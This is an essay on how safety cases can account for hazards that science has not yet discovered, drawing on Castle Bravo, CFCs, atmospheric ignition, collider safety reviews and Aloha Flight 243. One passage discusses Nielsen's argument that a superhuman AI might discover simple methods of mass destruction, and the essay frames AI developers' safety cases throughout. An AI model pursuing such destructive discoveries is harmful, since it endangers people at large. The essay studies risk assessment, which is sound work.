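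Stanford's most detailed evidence comes from the study of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the same part in the child. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford argued that Darwin overlooked a different kind of explanation, that parent and child resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Francis Galton tested Darwin's theory by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours. The transfusions did not affect the colour of the rabbits' offspring, and Galton later proposed a theory of the kind Darwin had missed. But neither Galton nor August Weismann, who developed the idea further, thought of gene regulation, in which cells carry the same genes and switch different ones on. Weismann supposed that cells differ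 because each kind receives a different portion of the hereditary material.

Votsis objects that three theories of heredity are too small a sample to support a conclusion about science in general. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that such cases show at most that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when they exist, which leaves open whether any exist now. But it also points out that the scientists in Stanford's cases were reasonably sure they had covered the possibilities. Their confidence was poor evidence that they had, so a team that has just finished a long list of hazards should be wary of feeling sure that the list is complete.

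In 1993, the philosopher Philip Kitcher answered earlier worries about possible rival theories by writing that he would consider doubting a theory once somebody produced a serious rival. That rule suits a scientist choosing a theory to work with, but not a safety case, because the developer has to show that the system is safe, and a hazard can do harm before anyone has described it. A new theory need not bring a new danger, though. Bridges designed with Newton's equations stayed up after relativity replaced his mechanics. Stanford's history gives reason to expect surprises in fundamental science, but he did not count how many of them made anything more dangerous.

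### The probability of "none of the above"

An assessor who expects surprises might try to give them a probability. In Bayesian reasoning, people start with a probability for each hypothesis and multiply it by the hypothesis's likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. They then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The rescaling works only if the list of hypotheses is complete. The statistician George Barnard raised this problem in an exchange published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed a way to complete the list, a "catch-all" hypothesis that all the stated hypotheses are false. With a catch-all C and evidence E, the formula for the first hypothesis is

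P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁)P(E | H₁) / [P(H₁)P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ)P(E | Hₙ) + P(C)P(E | C)].

The last factor, P(E | C), is the problem. We can calculate the probability of an eclipse on a given day from Newton's theory, but not from "some theory that nobody has stated". In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon (1990) called this likelihood "utterly intractable" because working it out would mean predicting the future course of science.

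In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) illustrate the problem with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five test positive, which has a probability of 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, for a careless one. If she initially thought the two equally likely, the odds are now more than three million to one that the kitchen is careless. Then she realises that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every dish test positive.

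Suppose she had given "some other explanation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and split the rest equally between the two kitchens. The probability of the other explanation would rise to 86% if it made five positive tests certain, as contaminated strips do, and fall to zero if it made them impossible. Until she thinks of the strips, she has no way to choose between these figures or any figure in between. A small starting probability therefore doesn't guarantee a small final one. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, concluded that it is sometimes unsafe to leave very improbable theories out of such a calculation.

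Salmon avoided the problem by comparing only stated theories, since dividing one theory's probability by another's cancels out the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all but, like Shimony, do not give it a number. When somebody states a new theory, its probability comes out of the catch-all, and the ratios between the older theories' probabilities stay the same.

The inspector's odds of three million to one were correct as a comparison, but they could still have led her to close a clean kitchen. Although ratios are often enough for choosing between theories, a safety case has to show that the total probability of harm is below some limit. That total includes P(U), the probability of harm from unlisted hazards, which does not cancel.

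*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* shows how a large catch-all, the probability reserved for theories nobody has thought of, limits confidence in the best theory. If the best theory has a probability of 30%, its known rivals share 40%, and the catch-all has 30%, then ruling out every known rival while learning nothing about the catch-all raises the best theory only to 50%. The paper suggests that a science's long stability, despite vigorous attempts to find alternatives, could eventually justify a smaller catch-all, though perhaps not within the lifetime of anyone now alive. A safe operating record helps less with undiscovered hazards, because ten years without an accident are about as likely if somebody will make a dangerous discovery in the eleventh year as if nobody ever will.

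Doubt about unknown hazards can be taken too far. Shimony warned in *Vindication* that scepticism will block inquiry if people let possible but unspecified biases undermine every test of a hypothesis. Similarly, if reviewers could reject a safety case merely by mentioning the unknown, they would have to reject every safety case.

### Elements and energies predicted in advance

Scientists have sometimes predicted undiscovered things in detail. In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and chemical behaviour, and found a repeating pattern with gaps in it. Two years later he published detailed predictions for three missing elements, worked out from their neighbours in the table. For the one below silicon he predicted an atomic weight of 72 and a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Clemens Winkler discovered it in 1886 and named it germanium.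 The modern values are 72.6 and 5.3.

Popper could fairly reply to this apparent counterexample that Mendeleev already had the important knowledge, the pattern, when he predicted what chemists would find. The pattern did not help him predict things outside it. His table had no column for the noble gases, and when chemists discovered argon in 1894, he suspected that it was a form of nitrogen. He later predicted two elements lighter than hydrogen, which do not exist. He also could not have worked out from germanium's place in the table that physicists would use it to build the first transistor in 1947. A safety assessor usually cares more about what a discovery makes possible than about properties such as density, which Mendeleev could predict.

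Francis Aston's work at Cambridge is a better model for safety assessors. Around 1920, Aston measured the masses of atoms precisely enough to show that four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than one helium atom. The modern difference is about 0.7%. By Einstein's formula E = mc², turning a kilogram of hydrogen into helium would release

0.007 × (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ joules,

about as much as 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Nobody knew how to do it. The astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that the stars do, and that people might one day control this energy for the good of the human race "or for its suicide". In his 1922 Nobel lecture, Aston raised the remote possibility that the process would be uncontrollable and would convert all the hydrogen on Earth at once, so that the planet would shine like a new star.

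Aston had estimated the energy without knowing any way to release it. This shows that someone can judge at least an upper limit on a harm without knowing its mechanism. But he could not tell from his measurements whether anyone would ever find a practical way to release the energy.

### Rutherford and Szilard in 1933

Rutherford was partly right when he dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the roughly half a million the proton carried. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, so in total the protons carried about three million times as much energy as the reactions released. Rutherford was therefore right to call this a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy",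 as *The Times* reported.

He mistakenly extended the conclusion from the methods he knew to the transformation of atoms in general. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes a similar error by Admiral William Leahy, who declared "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but his expertise came from chemical explosives, and the atomic bomb worked differently. Nielsen points out that a bomb made by bringing two inert lumps of metal together seems obviously impossible to anyone who has never heard of nuclear weapons.

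Szilard could justify the conditional claim that an element which multiplied neutrons would sustain a chain reaction, but he could not show that such an element existed. In 1933, neither of the two men could have given a well-founded probability of an atomic bomb by 1945. But Szilard could say what to look for. Testing the elements would have been good advice even if none of them multiplied neutrons, because it would have taken little effort compared with the harm that could come from being wrong.

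### What the impossibility argument rules out

A forecast of a discovery can be about what will be discovered, whether or when that will happen, or the largest effect it could have. The forecasters had good grounds for only some of these forecasts.

| | Content | Existence | Date | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendeleev, 1871 | Weight, density and chemistry of three elements | Good grounds, from gaps in the pattern | No grounds | No grounds |
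| Aston, 1922 | No grounds | Unknown | No grounds | Energy per kilogram of hydrogen |
| Rutherford, 1933 | Only that known methods would fail | Unknown | No grounds | No new limit |
| Szilard, 1934 | What a suitable element would do, but not which one | Unknown | No grounds | No new limit |

Popper's argument applies most clearly to predicting the content of a discovery, since describing a discovery completely would amount to making it. The argument is much weaker against a forecast that some discovery will be made. Stanford's conclusion is a forecast of this kind, because he expects that unconceived alternatives exist but accepts that nobody can describe them. His work therefore doesn't support the claim that nothing can be known about undiscovered science.

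Discovery dates are harder to predict. Chemists found Mendeleev's three elements 4, 8 and 15 years after he predicted them in detail, and he had no way to know the order or the delays. A statistical forecast based on past delays is compatible with Popper's reasoning, but those delays range from months to more than a century, so the forecast would span a very wide range of dates.

The impossibility argument does not apply to the largest possible effect, because an assessor can calculate it from known laws. But the result depends on which laws are known at the time. Before Einstein published E = mc² in 1905, a physicist could have calculated a limit from the energy of chemical reactions, and it would have been far too low for nuclear reactions.

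### Limits set by physical law

A physical limit can be correct but much too loose to reassure anyone. The oceans contain about 1.6 × 10²⁰ kilograms of hydrogen. By Aston's reasoning, converting it all to helium would release about 10³⁵ joules, some 400 times the energy needed to pull the Earth apart against its own gravity. This is a correct upper limit on the energy, but the oceans are safe because ordinary hydrogen fuses extremely slowly. Even in the core of the Sun, a hydrogen nucleus takes billions of years on average to fuse. Physicists worked out the reactions only in the late 1930s, so they could not have set a reassuring limit before then.

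A limit on energy can also miss the harm. Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) discusses ice-nine, an imaginary form of water from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. It is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more of itself, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans without a large source of energy. Some people reply that if ice-nine were possible, it would have formed by chance long ago. Nielsen finds this only somewhat reassuring, because it is evidence that ice-nine will not form by accident soon, but somebody might design an arrangement of molecules that is far too unlikely to arise by chance.

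Nielsen also gives the real example of bacteria that evolved a form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, about 2.4 billion years ago, and very likely poisoned many other forms of life. Gene drives, which spread through animals' reproduction, are a smaller example. The energy limit for a store of TNT was useful because the damage came from energy inside the store. A hazard that can copy itself draws on its surroundings, so an assessor also has to put a limit on what it can draw from them.

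### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen's 2023 notes are about whether an AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. He believes the risk is real, partly because such an AI might discover simple methods of mass destruction that people have missed. But he describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make the case hard to argue. The most important is that if people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it does not require superhuman intelligence. So nobody can give a sceptic a detailed example of a danger that only a superhuman AI could discover.

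The second paradox is that describing a route to disaster in convincing detail would help somebody follow it, so responsible people keep their arguments vague. The third is that a strong enough argument would lead people to prevent the disaster. Nielsen compares this to climate change, where better evidence has helped increase investment in renewable energy. He thinks all three paradoxes hold whether or not the danger is real, and that they hinder people arguing on either side.

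Critics can reply that this makes the claim hard to test. Nielsen reports an AI investor's complaint that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go wrong. He sympathises with the frustration but thinks the vagueness is worth preserving. That defence would work equally well for a false claim. If nobody could produce a detailed scenario whether or not the danger existed, the lack of one should not change the estimated probability of the danger.

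Nielsen concedes that the current arguments for and against the risk are not very good, and he thinks many people choose their positions by instinct or group loyalty. He contrasts this with time dilation, the finding in relativity that moving clocks run slow, where the evidence quickly brought physicists to agree. In his 2024 essay, he suggests that training explains part of the disagreement. He suspects that physicists and chemists have some feeling for how much potential is hidden in matter, and that many economists do not.

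However, the main paradox applies only to complete descriptions. In 1939, after the discovery of fission, Szilard and Einstein could tell President Roosevelt in detail which materials would split and how the process would run away. Szilard could not have done so in 1934, but he could name a property to look for and the experiments that would find it. When indium failed his test, he could rule it out. A person who fears an undiscovered hazard today can sometimes do the same, by naming a condition that would make it possible and a result that would count against it. If they name neither, the fear may still be right, but a reviewer cannot check it.

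## What happens when a safety judgement rests on missing or mistaken science?

Every safety judgement takes some science as given, and careful people can get the judgement wrong when that science is incomplete. American weapons designers made this mistake in 1954, when they tested a hydrogen bomb that was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected.

### The missing reaction at Castle Bravo

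The test, Castle Bravo, took place on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tonnes of TNT. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) puts the designers' prediction at 6 megatons, while other accounts put it anywhere from 4 to 8.

Its fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to stay inert. But a fast neutron can break up lithium-7 too:

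lithium-7 + neutron → helium + tritium + neutron.

The supposedly inert lithium made extra tritium, and each reaction left a neutron free to cause others. The extra tritium fuelled more fusion, which sent more fast neutrons into the bomb's uranium. The uranium split and produced much of the fallout.

The fallout drifted onto inhabited atolls to the east. Atomic Archive's *The BRAVO Test* counts 236 islanders in its path. The people of Rongelap, the worst affected, waited about two days for evacuation. Many suffered burns and lost hair, and many of the children later developed thyroid tumours. The fallout also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

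A careful assessor could have foreseen this without new laws of physics. Lithium-7 makes up more than 90% of natural lithium, and physicists in the early 1950s could fire fast neutrons at it in a laboratory. The assessor could have noticed that the prediction depended on 60% of the bomb's lithium being inert, and asked for a measurement at the neutron energies inside the bomb.

Even without the measurement, the assessor could have worked out a rough ceiling on the yield. If all the lithium had produced tritium as readily as lithium-6, the bomb would have had 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as much tritium, and 2.5 × 6 megatons is 15 megatons. The exact match with the actual yield is luck, since yield is not simply proportional to fuel, but the planners would still have had a reason to clear a much larger area.

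### A refrigerant that was safe in the kitchen

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, and his colleagues chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, as a safer replacement. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley inhaled a lungful of one CFC and blew out a candle with it. This showed that the gas was neither very poisonous nor flammable.

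The danger came to light 44 years later. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom can then destroy ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from most of the Sun's ultraviolet light:

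Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Destroying ozone leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

An assessor in 1930 could have known some of this. Physicists already knew that a layer of ozone blocks ultraviolet light, and that year Sydney Chapman published the first good account of how sunlight makes and destroys it. In 1934 the Cambridge chemists Ronald Norrish and G. H. J. Neville described how chlorine and light together break down ozone in the laboratory. An assessor could therefore have asked where gases as stable as CFCs would end up. But nobody could have answered with any confidence, because instruments sensitive enough to detect traces of them in the air did not exist until the late 1950s.

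Even measuring CFCs in the air did not settle whether they were harmful. James Lovelock detected a CFC all the way across the Atlantic with an instrument he had invented, but in 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that these compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". Molina and Rowland's paper the following year was also incomplete. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and chemists traced it to reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds, which earlier models had left out.

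Midgley's safety argument was also narrow, covering only poisoning and fire in a building with a leaking refrigerator. The damage to the ozone layer came from an industry that was making hundreds of thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year by the early 1970s, so no test of a single refrigerator could have revealed it.

### Why the physicists were right about the air

In 1942, Edward Teller, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat, until the whole atmosphere burned. This was a far worse possibility than a miscalculated yield. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how Teller raised it with colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division. They concluded that it could not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set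 out the reasoning in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602.

The physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that the air would lose, mainly as radiation from its electrons. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overestimated it by assuming that any two nuclei that touched would react.

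Even then, the energy losses always exceeded the gains. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. No bomb under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and the physicists found another way for the air to lose energy that would stop the reaction even if one could.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the analysis convincing but notes that its authors left open a remote possibility that the burning could spread in a more complicated way. They called for further work and gave no probability of disaster. Yet in 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had been willing to accept a chance of disaster of up to three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation had produced such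 a number. He asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

LA-602, the atmospheric ignition calculation, and the Castle Bravo yield prediction came from the same laboratory, eight years apart, and both depended on nuclear reactions that physicists did not fully understand. LA-602 used the highest plausible rate for the unknown reaction, so new findings about nitrogen would probably have made the atmosphere look safer. The Bravo designers effectively set the rate of a lithium-7 reaction to zero, which meant that any error in that assumption could only make the bomb more powerful than predicted.

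### Letting cosmic rays run the experiment

Particle accelerators revived the fear of destroying the Earth by accident. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York in 2000, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened at the European laboratory CERN in 2008, critics suggested that a collision might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet. They also suggested that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, or tip empty space into a lower-energy state, in a bubble that would spread at the speed of light.

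One answer relies on theory. Most physicists expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once, by a process Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974. But nobody had observed this, and physicists build colliders to look for places where current theories fail.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relied mainly on a different argument. Cosmic rays, particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some with far more energy than any accelerator can produce. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them per second strike each square centimetre with at least as much collision energy as the LHC. Over the Earth's surface and its 4.5 billion years, this comes to more than 3 × 10²² collisions. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ in each of its two main detectors, so the Earth had already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.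 For the visible universe, the equivalent is about 10³¹ programmes.

This argument is stronger than the theoretical one because it does not depend on knowing the right theory. Suppose one LHC programme had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the planet it ran on, whether by a known mechanism or by one that no physicist has conceived of. The chance of a planet surviving 100,000 such programmes would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

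However, the Earth's survival is biased evidence. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. The survival of the Moon and distant stars is better evidence, because people would still be here to notice if these had been destroyed. This evidence does not help with a bubble of altered space, which would reach us at the same moment as its light. For this case, they argued from the Earth's age that such disasters cannot be frequent, because most observers would then live on planets that formed earlier than ours.

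In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected to their correction, arguing that the Earth's formation date gives no information about disasters that destroy planets only after they form, such as those caused by strangelets. In an extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes and used the ages of planets and stars for most disasters.

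### Fast particles and slow ones

Cosmic-ray collisions also differ from collider collisions in how fast their products move. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at very high speed. A collider smashes two beams together head-on, so some of the products could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass through the planet and do no harm, while a slow one made in a collider might have time to grow.

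Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed this gap by assuming, contrary to Hawking, that the black holes never evaporate. They then looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes. Wherever they were unsure, they assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

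Extra dimensions of space, if they exist, would strengthen gravity below a certain distance, and how fast a black hole would grow depends on that distance. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the solar system will last. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every possible value.

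For strangelets, natural collisions matched the collider's less closely. RHIC collides gold nuclei, but gold is rare both in cosmic rays and on the Moon. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, therefore relied partly on collisions between iron nuclei, of which the Moon has experienced about 10²⁸. They acknowledged that a critic could avoid this bound by assuming that strangelets form only from gold, only at RHIC's energies, and only at rest. They found these assumptions implausible, but that judgement rests on theory, so even a natural experiment needs some theory to show that nature's conditions were similar enough.

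The RHIC physicists also misjudged what their bounds meant. According to Kent, an early version of their review said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after he criticised it. With six billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 10,000 means 600,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

### What nature has not tried

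An assessor can use natural events as evidence of safety when the feared process has already happened many times under similar conditions, in places where a disaster would have left visible signs. The natural trials must also far outnumber the artificial ones. Colliders met these conditions because cosmic rays already produce similar collisions.

Neither Castle Bravo nor CFCs had a natural precedent that could have shown whether they were safe. Lithium deuteride is never exposed to an atomic explosion in nature. Volcanoes and sea spray do release chlorine, but mostly in forms that dissolve in rain before they reach the stratosphere. The ozone layer's long survival would therefore have given an assessor in 1930 little evidence about CFCs, which contain chlorine but do not dissolve in rain.

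Tegmark and Bostrom acknowledge that their bound does not cover disasters that become possible only after people develop a technology, and they give engineered microorganisms as an example. As with ice-nine, a designer could make something far too unlikely to arise by chance, so the history of life is little evidence against a microbe that needs twenty deliberate changes at once. If an AI system helps people make things that do not occur in nature, its developers cannot use the cosmic-ray argument.

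### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Where nature offers no precedent, a safety judgement has to rest on a chain of reasoning, and the reasoning may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is not, so

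P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in ten thousand. Then

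P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷.

The real risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the physicists refined their figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 1%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, practically all the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

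A second argument helps much more. If it too has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, both fail only once in a million cases. The total risk then drops to about 1 in 900 million. But arguments often share assumptions. If the second fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, the total is about 1 in 90 million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for offering several arguments, each of which still works if the previous one fails.

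They also divided possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. They class Castle Bravo as an error in the model, because the designers applied a sound theory to too few reactions. Their example of an error in theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin calculated how long a molten planet would take to cool before anyone knew that radioactivity produces heat inside the Earth, so checking his arithmetic would not have exposed the problem. Of their cases, this is the closest to an undiscovered hazard, and it resembles the risk that cryptographers take when they rely on mathematical assumptions that may later prove false.

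### Are the last two numbers guesses?

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate either the chance that a safety argument is flawed or the risk if it is, but they offer some evidence on the chance of a flaw. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. An influential argument for RHIC's safety had about 30 steps. Even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

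The risk given a flaw is harder to pin down, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the chance of a flaw stays at one in a thousand and the claimed risk at one in a billion, the total varies as follows:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Zero | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

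Anyone who leaves out the two numbers and takes the report's one in a billion at face value is still guessing. They are using the top row of the table, which is usually the least plausible guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that risk managers routinely have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on either.

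Ord and colleagues also suggest working backwards from the risk people would accept. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and a disaster follows must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. The laboratory then has to defend that figure. In 2008, Ord and colleagues thought CERN had not yet done so and that its safety report should not be the last word.

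These replies give good reasons to distrust a tiny number, but they do not provide a better number. For a hazard with no known mechanism, any row of the table can be disputed, and the rows differ by a factor of 100,000.

Critics have also objected that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Undiscovered hazards have no known mechanism either, so the same answer would dismiss them too unless an assessor has some reason to think that going ahead is more dangerous than holding back. For a collider, the reason was that it would create conditions never before produced in a laboratory. A developer's critics would need something similar, such as evidence that a model speeds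 up research in a field that has produced weapons before.

### Epistemic accidents

Engineers make mistakes of this kind with ordinary machines too. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, defines an "epistemic accident" as one that happens because a technological assumption proves false, even though people had good reasons to believe it. Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its roof at 24,000 feet above Hawaii on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died, but the crew landed the plane.

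Boeing had designed the aircraft to survive a torn skin. Metal straps divided the fuselage into 10-inch squares, so that a crack would turn at a strap and open a small flap, letting the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers tested it by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times to imitate repeated flights and found no major cracks, but the Aloha aircraft failed after fewer than 90,000 flights.

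The test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had flown in warm, salty air, and had poorly bonded joints that let the salt water in. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivets and suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches. More cycles in a dry laboratory would still have left out the salt water and poor bonding, a separate problem from the statistical limits of testing a single fuselage.

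Downer contrasts this with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which small, familiar faults combine in an unlucky way, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. That combination of stuck valves and a hidden warning light may never recur, but a false belief about metal affects every aircraft whose design relies on it. An epistemic accident will therefore probably happen again unless engineers learn from the first. Downer expects such accidents more often in highly innovative systems, where engineers have less experience to draw on in correcting their theories.

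Whether Flight 243 fits the definition is debatable. According to the FAA's *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, the official finding was that the accident happened because the airline's maintenance programme failed to detect the damage. About six months earlier, the FAA had ordered airlines to inspect joints on early 737s for fatigue cracks, so people knew about at least part of the danger. Downer accepts that other readings are possible and that companies could use the idea to escape blame. He argues that epistemic accidents must still exist, because some accidents result from false beliefs and no test can remove every false belief.

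The accident also shows that two safeguards may offer less protection than they seem to when both depend on the same belief. Boeing and the airlines relied on inspectors to find cracks before they grew dangerous, and on the straps to contain any crack the inspectors missed. In theory, both would have to fail for the roof to come off. But both depended on the belief that a long crack would develop slowly from a short one. Instead, many short cracks joined at once. They had been too small for inspectors to find easily, and the crack they formed was too long for the straps to stop.

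## How do safety engineers treat hazards they have not identified?

The engineers who designed the Aloha aircraft knew that metal cracks, but they did not foresee how its roof would fail. Safety engineers expect their lists of hazards to have gaps like this. They have methods for finding missing hazards and recording the doubts that remain. Statisticians have also worked out how much people can infer from test results about failures nobody has seen yet.

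### How engineers search for hazards

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team works through the drawings of a plant one pipe or vessel at a time, combining words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, they ask what could cause it (a stopped pump or a closed valve), what would follow (the reactor overheats) and what would prevent the harm (an alarm or a second pump). The fixed words make the team consider deviations they might otherwise skip.

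A system can also do harm while every part works as intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to switch off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, and nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The software apparently switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

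Leveson and Thomas recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and ask when each command would be dangerous. For example, switching off a lander's engines is dangerous while it is still in the air. The analysts then look for reasons the software might do so anyway, such as a false signal from the lander's legs.

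Leveson and Thomas write that STPA can find "unknown unknowns" that engineers used to discover only once a system was running. The best evidence is a case in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) about a fertiliser plant that had a hydrogen fire. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team analysed its system for removing carbon dioxide and recommended 436 actions. The team did not notice that a gas supply valve needed to close when another unit shut down, and this omission contributed to the fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire later found the problem from the same early design information, with less than half the people and in less than half the time.

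One plant is limited evidence, and Leveson developed STPA herself. She acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. But Teikari, who reviewed the methods in 2014 for use in nuclear plants, found that STPA had caught faults in some systems that the older methods had missed.

Neither STPA nor HAZOP can prove that its list of hazards is complete. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) still lists a way to review completeness and find gaps as a goal for improving STPA. A HAZOP team can check that it has applied every guide word to every pipe on its drawings, but it can't check pipes missing from the drawings, and it judges consequences by the chemistry it knows.

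A 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how this can go wrong. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition later changed and, according to Leveson, nobody repeated the tests. The designers and operators all believed a runaway reaction was impossible. A HAZOP team with the same belief could have considered "more temperature" and concluded that nothing dangerous would follow.

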